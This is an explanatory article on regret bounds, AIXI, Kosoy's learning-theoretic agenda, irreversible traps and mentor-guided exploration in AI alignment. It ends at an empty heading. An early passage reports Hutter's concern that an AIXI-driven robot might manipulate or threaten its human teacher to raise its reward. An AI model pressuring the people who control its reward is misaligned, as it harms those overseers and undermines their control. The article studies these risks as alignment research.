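# Regret bounds as a middle ground between optimal agents and trained networks in AI alignment

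## What is a regret bound, and how does it differ from assuming an optimal agent?

A regret bound is a proved upper limit on how much reward an agent loses, compared with some better way of acting, while it learns how its environment works. Regret bounds come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, where researchers use them to compare algorithms. They are also useful in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Many arguments in alignment are about an optimal agent, which always takes the best available action. The AI systems in use are neural networks that are adjusted gradually by training, and nobody has shown that they always act optimally. An agent with a regret bound falls between the two, because it makes mistakes but a theorem limits the total reward it loses through them.

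### Optimal agents and trained policies

In the standard setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. The environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after each history that ends in an action. An optimal policy for a given environment has the highest expected reward possible there. A trained policy, which need not be optimal, is the policy a neural network computes after a finite run of gradient-based training, in which a program repeatedly shifts the network's parameters in the direction that improves a score.

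An agent that does not yet know its environment cannot follow the optimal policy from the first step, except by luck. Theorists therefore also use "optimal" in a weaker sense. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the highest expected reward averaged over a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might face. The most general agent of this kind is AIXI, which was proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and cannot be computed.

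*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains AIXI's one-line defining formula roughly as follows. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict its history so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The agent then plans backwards from the last step of its life. At that step it would take the action with the highest weighted average reward, and at each earlier step it would take the best action given how it will act later. No computer can carry this out exactly. A program can at most produce a series of improving guesses at the right action, and it can't determine when a guess is correct.

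*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. No agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

Hutter also raises safety questions about such an agent, using the example of a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and partly on a human teacher. He answers that the robot would likely improve itself, because that helps to increase reward. He also asks whether it would manipulate or threaten the teacher, and he calls many of these questions essentially unexplored even for AIXI. The worry about the teacher arises because the agent takes whatever course has the highest expected reward and the teacher controls part of that reward, so the agent will pressure the teacher if it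 expects more reward from doing so than from honest work. This argument assumes the agent is optimal, so it doesn't need to explain how the agent discovered this option, how much experience that took or what it tried before. For a trained network, those omitted steps are the ones in doubt.

### Regret, with two slot machines

Regret drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally and measures the shortfall. Over T steps,

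Regret(T) = reward of a stated comparison policy − reward of the agent,

with both rewards summed over the T steps and usually taken in expectation. A regret bound is a function of T that this difference provably never exceeds, either in every environment of a stated class or on average over a prior. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so a useful bound has to grow more slowly than that. Regret that does so is sublinear, and the average loss per step then goes to zero. An agent with a regret of √T, for instance, loses 100 in total over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Over a million steps it loses 1,000, which is 0.001 per step.

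The simplest case is a gambler choosing between two slot machines. Each play pays between 0 and 1, and the machines' mean payoffs differ by 0.1. The gambler has 10,000 plays but does not know which machine is better. One plan is to try each machine 500 times and then stay with whichever has the higher average. The comparison policy plays the better machine every time.

The trial phase plays the worse machine 500 times, losing an average of 0.1 each time, which adds 50 to the expected regret. If the worse machine happens to look better after the trial phase, using it for the remaining 9,000 plays adds another 900. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its mean, limits the chance of this to e^(−mΔ²), where m is the number of tries per machine and Δ is the difference in mean payoff. With m = 500 and Δ = 0.1, that is e^−5, or about 0.7%. This possibility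 therefore adds at most 9,000 × 0.1 × e^−5, or about 6, so the whole plan has an expected regret of at most about 56. Choosing at random on every play would have an expected regret of 500.

If the gambler had tried each machine only 100 times, exploration would have cost 10, but the limit on the cost of a wrong commitment would have risen to about 360. With 2,000 tries each, a wrong commitment would have been extremely rare, but exploration alone would have cost 200. A set of exercise solutions from the University of Mannheim uses the same split to find the best length for the trial phase. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the best length is ln(TΔ²)/Δ² tries per machine, which is about 460 here and lowers the bound to about 55. The formula requires Δ, which the gambler does not know.

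### Why the square root of T

Theorists call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after the "one-armed bandits" of casinos, and call each machine an arm. An algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without knowing Δ. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that trying every arm first and then committing to one gives a regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, when the length of the trial phase depends only on T and the number of arms. The gambler therefore learns which arm is best, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this method does not learn as efficiently as possible. The schedule ignores the results, so a gambler who has seen one machine pay far better after 50 tries keeps testing the other.

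The algorithm UCB ("upper confidence bound") adapts its choices to the payoffs it has seen. To each arm's average so far it adds a margin of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times it has played that arm, and it plays the arm with the highest sum. An arm can have the highest sum because its average is high or because the algorithm has rarely played it. If the algorithm still picks an arm after n plays, then, barring a very unlikely run of payoffs, that arm's mean is at most two margins below the best. Those n plays together therefore add no more than about √(n log T) to the regret. For K arms, the total is largest when the plays are divided evenly, and is then of order √(KT log T). Refined algorithms remove the logarithm.

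No algorithm can improve on √(KT) in general by more than a constant factor. Suppose that all K arms pay 1/2 on average except one, which pays slightly more. Telling arms apart when their means differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tries of each. If ε is about √(K/T), then T plays are too few to find the better arm reliably, and the gambler spends a sizeable share of them on the wrong arms. The loss is about T × √(K/T), which equals √(KT). For two arms and 10,000 plays, the difference that causes the most loss is around a hundredth. The gambler would detect a much larger difference early and would lose little by missing a much smaller one.

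This is a worst-case limit, meaning that every algorithm does this badly on some set of machines. On any fixed set of machines, UCB's regret eventually grows only like log T, although the constant multiplying log T becomes very large when two machines are nearly equal.

### Compared with what, and in which environments?

The gambler's regret had an obvious policy to compare against, but when actions have lasting effects, there are two possible comparisons. The agent's reward can be compared with what the best policy would have earned from the start, or with what it would earn from the situations the agent has reached. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses the first comparison, which is stricter, and gives an extreme example of how far the two can differ. If only immediate reward counts, an agent that always takes the largest immediate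 reward has zero regret under the second comparison, even though it may never go where the large rewards are. The second comparison also leaves out the reward lost by falling into a trap, meaning an irreversible mistake, because even the best policy can earn little afterwards.

Regret bounds also differ in whether they cover the worst case or the average. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, look for the algorithm that performs best in its least favourable environment within a class. Bayesian regret is instead averaged over a prior. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that a worst-case bound may be too pessimistic if the bad cases hardly ever occur, while the average depends on a prior that may be idealized or unknown. An average can also hide high regret in unlikely environments. For example, a Bayesian regret of 10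 is compatible with a regret of 10,000 in an environment with a prior probability of one in a thousand. AIXI's optimality is also defined by an average.

Bounds also differ in what they imply at a finite time. The figure of 56 for the slot machines applies to exactly 10,000 plays. "Of order √(KT)" gives a rate of growth but omits the constant, and "sublinear" gives only the limit of the average regret, which is zero.

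All of these quantities measure losses during learning, but developers usually train a network first and care mainly about how it performs afterwards. For any bandit algorithm, it is easy to convert regret into a measure of later performance. If the algorithm picks one of its T plays at random and repeats that choice from then on, its expected loss per play is its total regret divided by T. For the gambler, this is at most 0.0056.

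An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments that its learning method allows for. The gambler's class contains every pair of machines with fixed payoff probabilities, and AIXI's contains every computable environment. A hypothesis class is learnable if one policy achieves sublinear regret in every member. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives bandits as an example, along with environments that have finitely many hidden states and always let the agent get from any state to any other. A class is not learnable if it contains two environments in which the first move permanently determines the outcome and the right move in one is the wrong move in the other. AIXI's class includes such pairs, since short programs can produce them, so AIXI does not achieve sublinear regret in every environment even though it is optimal on average.

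The same essay proves that if a learnable class is countable and the prior gives every member nonzero weight, the Bayes-optimal policies achieve vanishing average regret in each member as the agent's time horizon grows. The Bayes-optimal agent is then one of many low-regret agents. Most of the others are easier to compute, so according to the essay, it is more reasonable to expect a low regret bound of a real algorithm than Bayes-optimality.

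All this presupposes realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. If the casino changes the payoffs at noon, the gambler's world is not a pair of fixed machines and the calculation with e^−5 no longer applies. The gambler may still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. (Some researchers relax the assumption with credal sets, hypotheses that leave part of the world open.)

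### A bound for environments with states

A slot machine's average payout doesn't depend on the gambler's earlier actions. Markov decision processes are somewhat more realistic. The environment is always in one of finitely many states, and the agent can see which one. The probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Jaksch and colleagues proved a regret bound for an algorithm called UCRL2 in this setting.

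UCRL2 applies UCB's optimism to whole environments. It uses its experience to estimate the mean reward and transition probabilities of every action in every state, with a margin of error for each estimate. Among the decision processes that fit within these margins, it selects the one that would allow the highest average reward, then computes and follows a near-optimal policy for it. If the rewards are lower than predicted, the new data narrow the margins. UCRL2 computes a new policy once it has used some action in some state as often in the current episode as in all earlier episodes together.

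The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for any T greater than 1,

Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each and T the number of steps. The user picks δ, the accepted probability that the bound fails. Regret is measured against T times the highest long-run average reward that any policy can attain. D is the diameter, the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. D appears in the bound because an exploratory action can land the agent in a bad part of the environment, and getting back may take up to D steps on average. If some state has no way back, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm receives S and A in advance but, as *Selecting the State-Representation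 in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out, does not need to know D.

Doubling the number of states or the diameter doubles the bound. Dividing the bound by T gives a limit on the average loss per step, which shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes roughly four times as many steps. The factor of 34 and the sizes of D and S determine how long the agent must run before the bound is less than T, the largest possible loss.

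Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, and for all but very small values of S, A, D and T, some decision process makes expected regret at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). Growth with √T is therefore unavoidable here too, but the dependence on D and S left room for improvement. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound of order √(DΓSAT) for a variant of the algorithm, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. Apart from logarithms and constants, this exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of √Γ.

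### Optimal agent, low-regret agent, trained network

A goal, a prior and a time horizon determine what an optimal agent does in every situation, except when actions tie, so we can deduce a lot about it by reasoning alone. This description leaves out the computation needed to find those actions, and for AIXI no finite amount is enough. Genewein and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the theory of AIXI, regard the gap between AIXI and deep learning as an open problem.

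A regret bound is compatible with many kinds of behaviour. Suppose an agent acts optimally except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers, where it takes the worst available action. If each mistake reduces reward by at most 1 and has no later effects, the agent's regret after T steps is at most √T. That is as good a rate as theory allows in general, yet the agent never stops making gross errors. A low-regret agent also does not have to settle on one policy. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a toy example in which UCRL2 switches between two policies indefinitely. The bound limits only total regret, and leaves open which steps contribute to it, what the agent computes, and what it would do outside its hypothesis class.

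Developers of a trained network have every parameter and can run it on any input, but they generally have no theorem that relates its performance to the best attainable reward. Foster and Rakhlin leave policy gradient methods, a mainstay of deep reinforcement learning, out of their monograph. They note that existing guarantees for these methods require training data that already cover the relevant states, and that little is known about how the methods explore beyond the simplest settings. Developers can measure a network's regret on tasks where the best policy is known, but that measurement alone does not establish its regret on untested tasks.

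## Why do some alignment researchers ask for learning guarantees instead of optimality?

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that tries to base AI alignment on proved guarantees about learning. Vanessa Kosoy first described it in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which Kosoy defines as systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. These include humans and possible future AI systems. Kosoy concentrates on agents because the dangers that concern her come from AI systems that plan towards the wrong goals, and because she expects any defence against such systems to need the same planning ability.

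Researchers working on the agenda usually start by asking what guarantee an intelligent or aligned agent should provably satisfy. They then look for an algorithm that satisfies it, mainly to show that one exists. In 2018 Kosoy also proposed that researchers first establish how much data a task requires and only later how much computation.

### What AIXI leaves out

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI, an agent that learns from observations, prefers simple explanations and plans ahead, all of which Kosoy expects of any intelligent agent. The paper then lists five problems that AIXI leaves open.

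One is computation. Limiting the running time of the programs that AIXI considers typically produces an agent that is computable in principle but still far too slow. Efficient algorithms do exist for some narrower priors, such as those over decision processes with few states. These priors exclude irreversible mistakes, usually give no preference to simple hypotheses, and are too limited to model the real world. (Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning already uses something like the right prior.)

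AIXI also has no guarantee for any particular environment. Its goals are too narrow because they depend only on what it observes. It can't directly value fewer people having malaria, only observations that suggest this. It also measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how easily a program can generate the agent's own observations. Physicists instead look for simple laws about particles and fields, which would become far more complicated if rewritten as laws about the colours on one person's retina. Finally, AIXI defines an ideal agent, so it gives no method for deciding which existing systems are agents or what goals they have. Researchers would need such a method to infer human values from human behaviour, or to recognize an agent that has formed by accident during training.

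### One world instead of an average

AIXI is optimal on average over its prior, but it operates in only one world, and being optimal on average doesn't guarantee that it will do well there. Regret bounds address this missing guarantee. Kosoy concludes that it is unclear why a Bayes-optimal agent should do especially well in our universe, or why an agent that does well here should be Bayes-optimal. The prior may not even include our universe, a problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses.

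Kosoy then defines learning by behaviour. An agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact. Suppose the right-hand slot machine pays 0.1 more per play than the left-hand one. A gambler has learned this once they keep playing the right-hand machine. If their expected regret is at most 56 over 10,000 plays, they play the worse machine at most 560 times on average, since each such play loses 0.1. If the same limit holds whichever machine is better, the gambler can learn either fact, and the bound also limits how long this takes. This doesn't match Kosoy's definition exactly, because a low-regret agent may still make occasional mistakes.

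For alignment, how fast an AI system learns matters as much as whether it learns at all. Developers who expect a system to learn human values need to know whether it will receive enough information to do so within a practical time, and they can't determine this from Bayes-optimality alone.

Kosoy also takes human history as a hint that such guarantees exist. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can also write software and design rockets. This evidence is weaker because evolution may have given humans a prior that happens to suit our world, with no guarantee that it would work in others.

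Regret bounds also rest on a choice, as a defender of AIXI could point out, because somebody has to pick the hypothesis class. But a worst-case bound does not depend on the probability assigned to each environment, whereas optimality under a prior does, and the wrong probabilities can do great damage.

### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. The language is determined by the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky or malicious choice of this machine can make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly.

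Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as always playing the left-hand slot machine. It puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows that policy, but yields zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this endless zero reward "hell". The remaining weight goes to AIXI's ordinary prior, so every computable environment still has some weight and the result still counts as a universal prior.

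Suppose the ordinary prior has a weight of about 1%, so the agent is 99% sure that leaving the left-hand machine leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most about 0.01 per step from leaving. It stays if it expects more than that from the left-hand machine. It can therefore stay indefinitely at a machine that pays 0.02, even if the next machine pays 0.9 and the real casino never punishes leaving.

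Further experience does not help, because as long as the agent stays, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations, so the agent remains 99% sure. The change to the programming language is also small by one measure, since Leike and Hutter's formula implies that ordinary programs need to be only about 7 bits longer.

Some versions of AIXI score close to the lowest possible value on a standard measure of intelligence, which averages reward over all computable environments, weighted by a reference prior. If the reference prior is badly chosen, almost any computable policy can come close to the top score, including one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of universal machine.

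Pure prediction avoids this weakness because someone predicting a computable sequence of bits sees each bit whether or not the prediction was right. Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but may never learn what another policy would have earned.

The theorem shows that bad priors exist, but a sensible prior might not lead to the same failure. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and one serious attempt failed because the equation that would have defined it has no solution.

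Extra exploration is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as one option, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that approaches optimal behaviour on average over time, whichever universal machine is used, but has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful.

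They also note an exception, consistent with the earlier result about learnable classes. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes in every Markov decision process in the class, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches optimal behaviour in each of them as the agent looks further and further ahead. Bayes-optimality therefore tends to agree with low regret unless the agent has to consider that a single experiment might ruin it.

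### A 20-bit password

Ruling out irreversible mistakes does not make every simple environment quick to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows this with a password game. The agent types a 0 or a 1 at each step, and the terminal checks the password after, say, 20 bits. A correct password takes the agent to a winning state, where it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay. All other states give no reward. After a wrong password, the terminal clears and the agent starts again.

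The game has a short description, made up of these rules and the 20-bit password. An agent that knows the password can also get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps, because it needs up to 19 to finish a wrong entry and then up to 20 to enter the right one.

An agent that doesn't know the password has to guess among 2^20 (1,048,576) possibilities, and each failure rules out just one. If all are equally likely, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average, which take about 10.5 million steps. A policy that starts by entering the password would have earned 1 on nearly all of those steps, so the agent's regret is also about 10.5 million.

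Kosoy uses the game to rule out a natural hope. Theorists might expect a general regret bound of order

K^α · D^β · T^γ,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, D is the diameter and T is the number of steps. The exponents are constants, with γ less than 1. The hope is reasonable because K measures how much the agent has to learn. Kosoy points out that Russo and Van Roy proved a similar result for bandits, in which regret grows with the square root of the information to be learned.

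If α = β = 1, γ = 1/2, and K counts only the password's 20 bits, the formula gives 20 × 39 × 1,024, or about 800,000, over 2^20 steps. The agent has time to try only one in 20 of the possible passwords, so its regret averages about a million. For a 40-bit password and 2^40 steps, the formula gives about 3.3 billion, but the regret is about 1.1 trillion. Even with larger constants or exponents, the formula gives less than the regret once the password is long enough, as long as γ stays below 1.

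The bound for UCRL2 is consistent with this example because it depends on the number of states, which is over a million here. Kosoy does not blame the agent, since no agent could guess faster. Any bound that covers all simple environments without traps must include a factor of about 2^K, which would make it useless for a realistic model of the world. A practical theory therefore has to assume more about the environment than simplicity, for example that it consists of parts the agent can learn separately.

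### Why look for a theory at all?

Kosoy gives two main reasons for wanting theory. The first is that data from existing systems may not extend to new ones. In an interview with Will Petillo, she warns that a measured trend can hold until behaviour suddenly changes, or until developers switch to different algorithms. She contrasts this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can project beyond recorded temperatures. If they had only a correlation, people could argue forever about whether it would continue. She thinks AI researchers are in that position.

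The second reason comes from cryptography, where researchers prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions, some of which are unproved conjectures with strong evidence behind them. People can then see which assumptions to check, though the proof doesn't protect a user who chooses their birthday as a password. Kosoy wants similar proofs that an AI design is aligned, so that confidence in the design would depend on assumptions that people can examine.

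Some researchers prefer to begin with existing algorithms. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how to make future general AI act as intended, on the assumption that it may share many qualities with current machine learning. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about how the course of training affects a model's behaviour in new situations. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere, and a regret bound for a different algorithm does not show whether a given network will do so. Experiments on the network at least test the system that people will use, whereas applying a theorem about an idealized agent to that system requires a further argument.

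Kosoy accepts that experiments are necessary, but told Petillo that alignment has too few theorists to make good use of them. She thinks researchers could make the theory useful by combining it with a future theory of deep learning, using it to design new algorithms, or building practical systems by analogy with algorithms they understand. Each of these takes time. In the interview, Kosoy expected AI to pose an existential risk only after several decades, but said that MIRI had turned to policy because it thought there was too little time to develop the theory. The case for studying current networks directly is stronger if less time remains.

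### The agenda in 2026

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but she was unsure whether it would arrive in time and wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. She is research lead of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is also doing a PhD at the Technion in Israel. Her funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes CORAL as a team of two, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing.

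CORAL's current research topics follow from the gaps in AIXI. The group studies how learners can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, which might greatly reduce the data and computation they need. It also studies agents that reason about their own thinking, partly to handle traps, and agents that have to learn about each other.

Most of the recent papers concern infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis gives regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of the bandit problem. Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to a broader class of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments in which infra-Bayesian agents did better than standard methods in the worst case.

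In 2018, Kosoy left questions of computation for later. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) addresses them with an efficient algorithm for one special case of the infra-Bayesian bandit problem, with regret of order √T apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. They describe the work as a small step towards the efficient learners that alignment may require.

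## What if one mistake cannot be undone?

A gambler who tries the worse slot machine loses a little and can switch, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. A proof using just two environments shows that an agent that learns only from its own experience can't guarantee sublinear regret if its environment may contain traps like this, where a mistake can't be undone.

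### Two doors

An agent has to choose between a left door and a right door. In the first environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, and the right door gives 0. In the second environment, the doors are swapped. The agent sees nothing before it chooses, so the probability p that it picks the left door is the same in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

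Choosing at random doesn't help, since p = 1/2 only makes the two losses equal. Faster learning doesn't help either, because the agent already knows which environment it is in after one step but can no longer use that knowledge. If both environments are equally likely, every policy earns the same on average, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and has an average regret of T/2.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives almost the same example and concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge. Kosoy points out that for any task people can already do, somebody has that knowledge. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down formally.

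### How standard bounds avoid traps

Most regret bounds assume that mistakes can be undone. The bound of Jaksch and colleagues requires a finite diameter, which means the agent can get back from any state. Other bounds divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one. If an episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that picks the wrong door loses at most 100 steps' worth of reward and chooses correctly from then on. Some theorists instead use the more lenient comparison, which measures the agent against the best policy from the states it has reached and so ignores the loss from entering a trap.

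Under any of these assumptions, an agent can safely try everything. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret in this forgiving sense, for sufficiently general classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a video game, but it rules the algorithms out for surgery or flying a spaceship, unless they can learn in a simulator that reproduces everything that matters about the real task. Plaut and colleagues doubt that a simulator could do this for a very general agent, because such an agent will sooner or later meet situations that its training did not include.

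### The cost of trying everything

One response to traps is to require something weaker than sublinear regret, such as asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, so an agent stuck in a trap meets the standard trivially. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that such agents exist, at least if they look only a bounded distance ahead.

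Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this modest guarantee is dangerous. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens at some point or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability, but an agent in the real world that can't destroy itself by any means has lost most of its options.

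The proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it keeps coming across a red button, presses it five times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is the maximum for ever. The agent never presses a sixth time, so its experience is the same in both. But in the second environment it misses out on those rewards for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. To keep its guarantee it has to press a sixth time, and the same argument applies to the seventh. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand presses is about 0.004%.

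The argument makes three assumptions. First, no course of action in the real environment stays close to the maximum reward for ever. An agent that found such a course could stop exploring, although the agents that theorists have constructed try everything even without this assumption. Second, the opportunity for destruction keeps recurring, in situations that a program could recognize and with a probability of success that stays above some fixed level. Third, the guarantee must cover every computable environment, because an agent that could rule out heavenly red buttons in advance would have no reason to keep pressing them.

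AIXI survives by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one. The risky action gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the reward never coming. The agent discounts each later step by a further 10%. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another test is then worth at most 0.455 on a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent never tests again, even if the risky action starts to give rewards at step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it was sensible of him not to try.

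### Handing a step to an adviser

An agent that stops exploring because of its prior has no guarantee for the particular world it is in. Kosoy's 2019 paper restores one by letting the agent learn from an adviser. On any step, the agent can act for itself or let the adviser act and see what the adviser does and what happens next. Kosoy proves a regret bound for this setup in environments that may contain traps and never restart.

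The adviser must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It must also take the best long-run action with probability above some fixed number ε, which can be small. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser's habits.

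The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks whether all the remaining hypotheses give the adviser some chance of taking that action in the current state. If they do, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the adviser never enters traps. If even one hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take it, the agent lets the adviser act for that step. The agent then updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. Without the threshold, one very unlikely hypothesis could keep the agent asking for help long after it had learned enough.

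In the two-door example, an agent that plans to go left has a second hypothesis under which the adviser would never go left, so it lets the adviser choose. The adviser goes left, which refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent has solved the problem with one request and no regret.

The same reasoning limits the number of requests in general. The agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so it learns something from every answer. Its uncertainty starts at ln N, and each answer reduces it on average by at least the order of ηε. The expected number of requests is therefore at most of the order of ln N / (ηε).

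Kosoy measures time with a discount factor γ, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of γⁿ. The agent then effectively looks H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With the best η and interval length, regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of requests like H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, that means a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 requests, ignoring constants. But the constants are large, and the regret bound for each hypothesis includes a factor of about N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for a list of 100 hypotheses. Designers also have to fix the horizon in advance, because η and the interval length depend on it.

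The adviser's first condition lets the agent test whether an action is safe by watching the adviser. The agent can adopt only actions that the adviser might take, so it needs the second condition to become better than the adviser. Handing every step to the adviser would not be enough, because an adviser who plays at random in a casino without traps satisfies both conditions but loses a fixed amount per play. The finite list keeps the total amount to be learned finite, but if the truth isn't on the list, the test doesn't show that an action is safe.

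### Mentors in unrestricted environments

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment, so it is not limited to a finite list of hypotheses or a finite set of states. It explores only by letting a mentor act, and it is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn from watching. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. As with Kosoy's adviser, there is only a finite amount to learn, here because the prior has finite entropy.

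They also tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The theorem covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration, though, so Mentee can still destroy itself while doing what it mistakenly believes is best.

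*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this remaining danger. Its agent keeps the most probable models of the world until their total probability exceeds β, for example 99%. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if these predict clearly more reward than its own worst case, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

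This agent also matches its mentor in the limit and asks less and less often. In addition, Cohen and Hutter prove that it respects precedent. Choose any event that a computer could recognize within set limits on time and memory, and that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the relative weight of an altered copy in which all reward stops for ever once the event happens. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the true environment, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps the copy among the environments it considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. Leike and Hutter used the same imaginary punishment in their dogmatic prior to keep AIXI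 playing a bad slot machine, but the pessimistic agent has a mentor who can show it that the next machine is harmless.

Designers don't need to describe the disasters they fear, or even think of them. The drawback is that the theorem applies equally to welcome events that have never happened. β may also have to be very close to 1. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β within 10⁻¹¹ of 1, although a long initial period in which the mentor takes every action would raise w. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on lost reward or on the number of requests, and they note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

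### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

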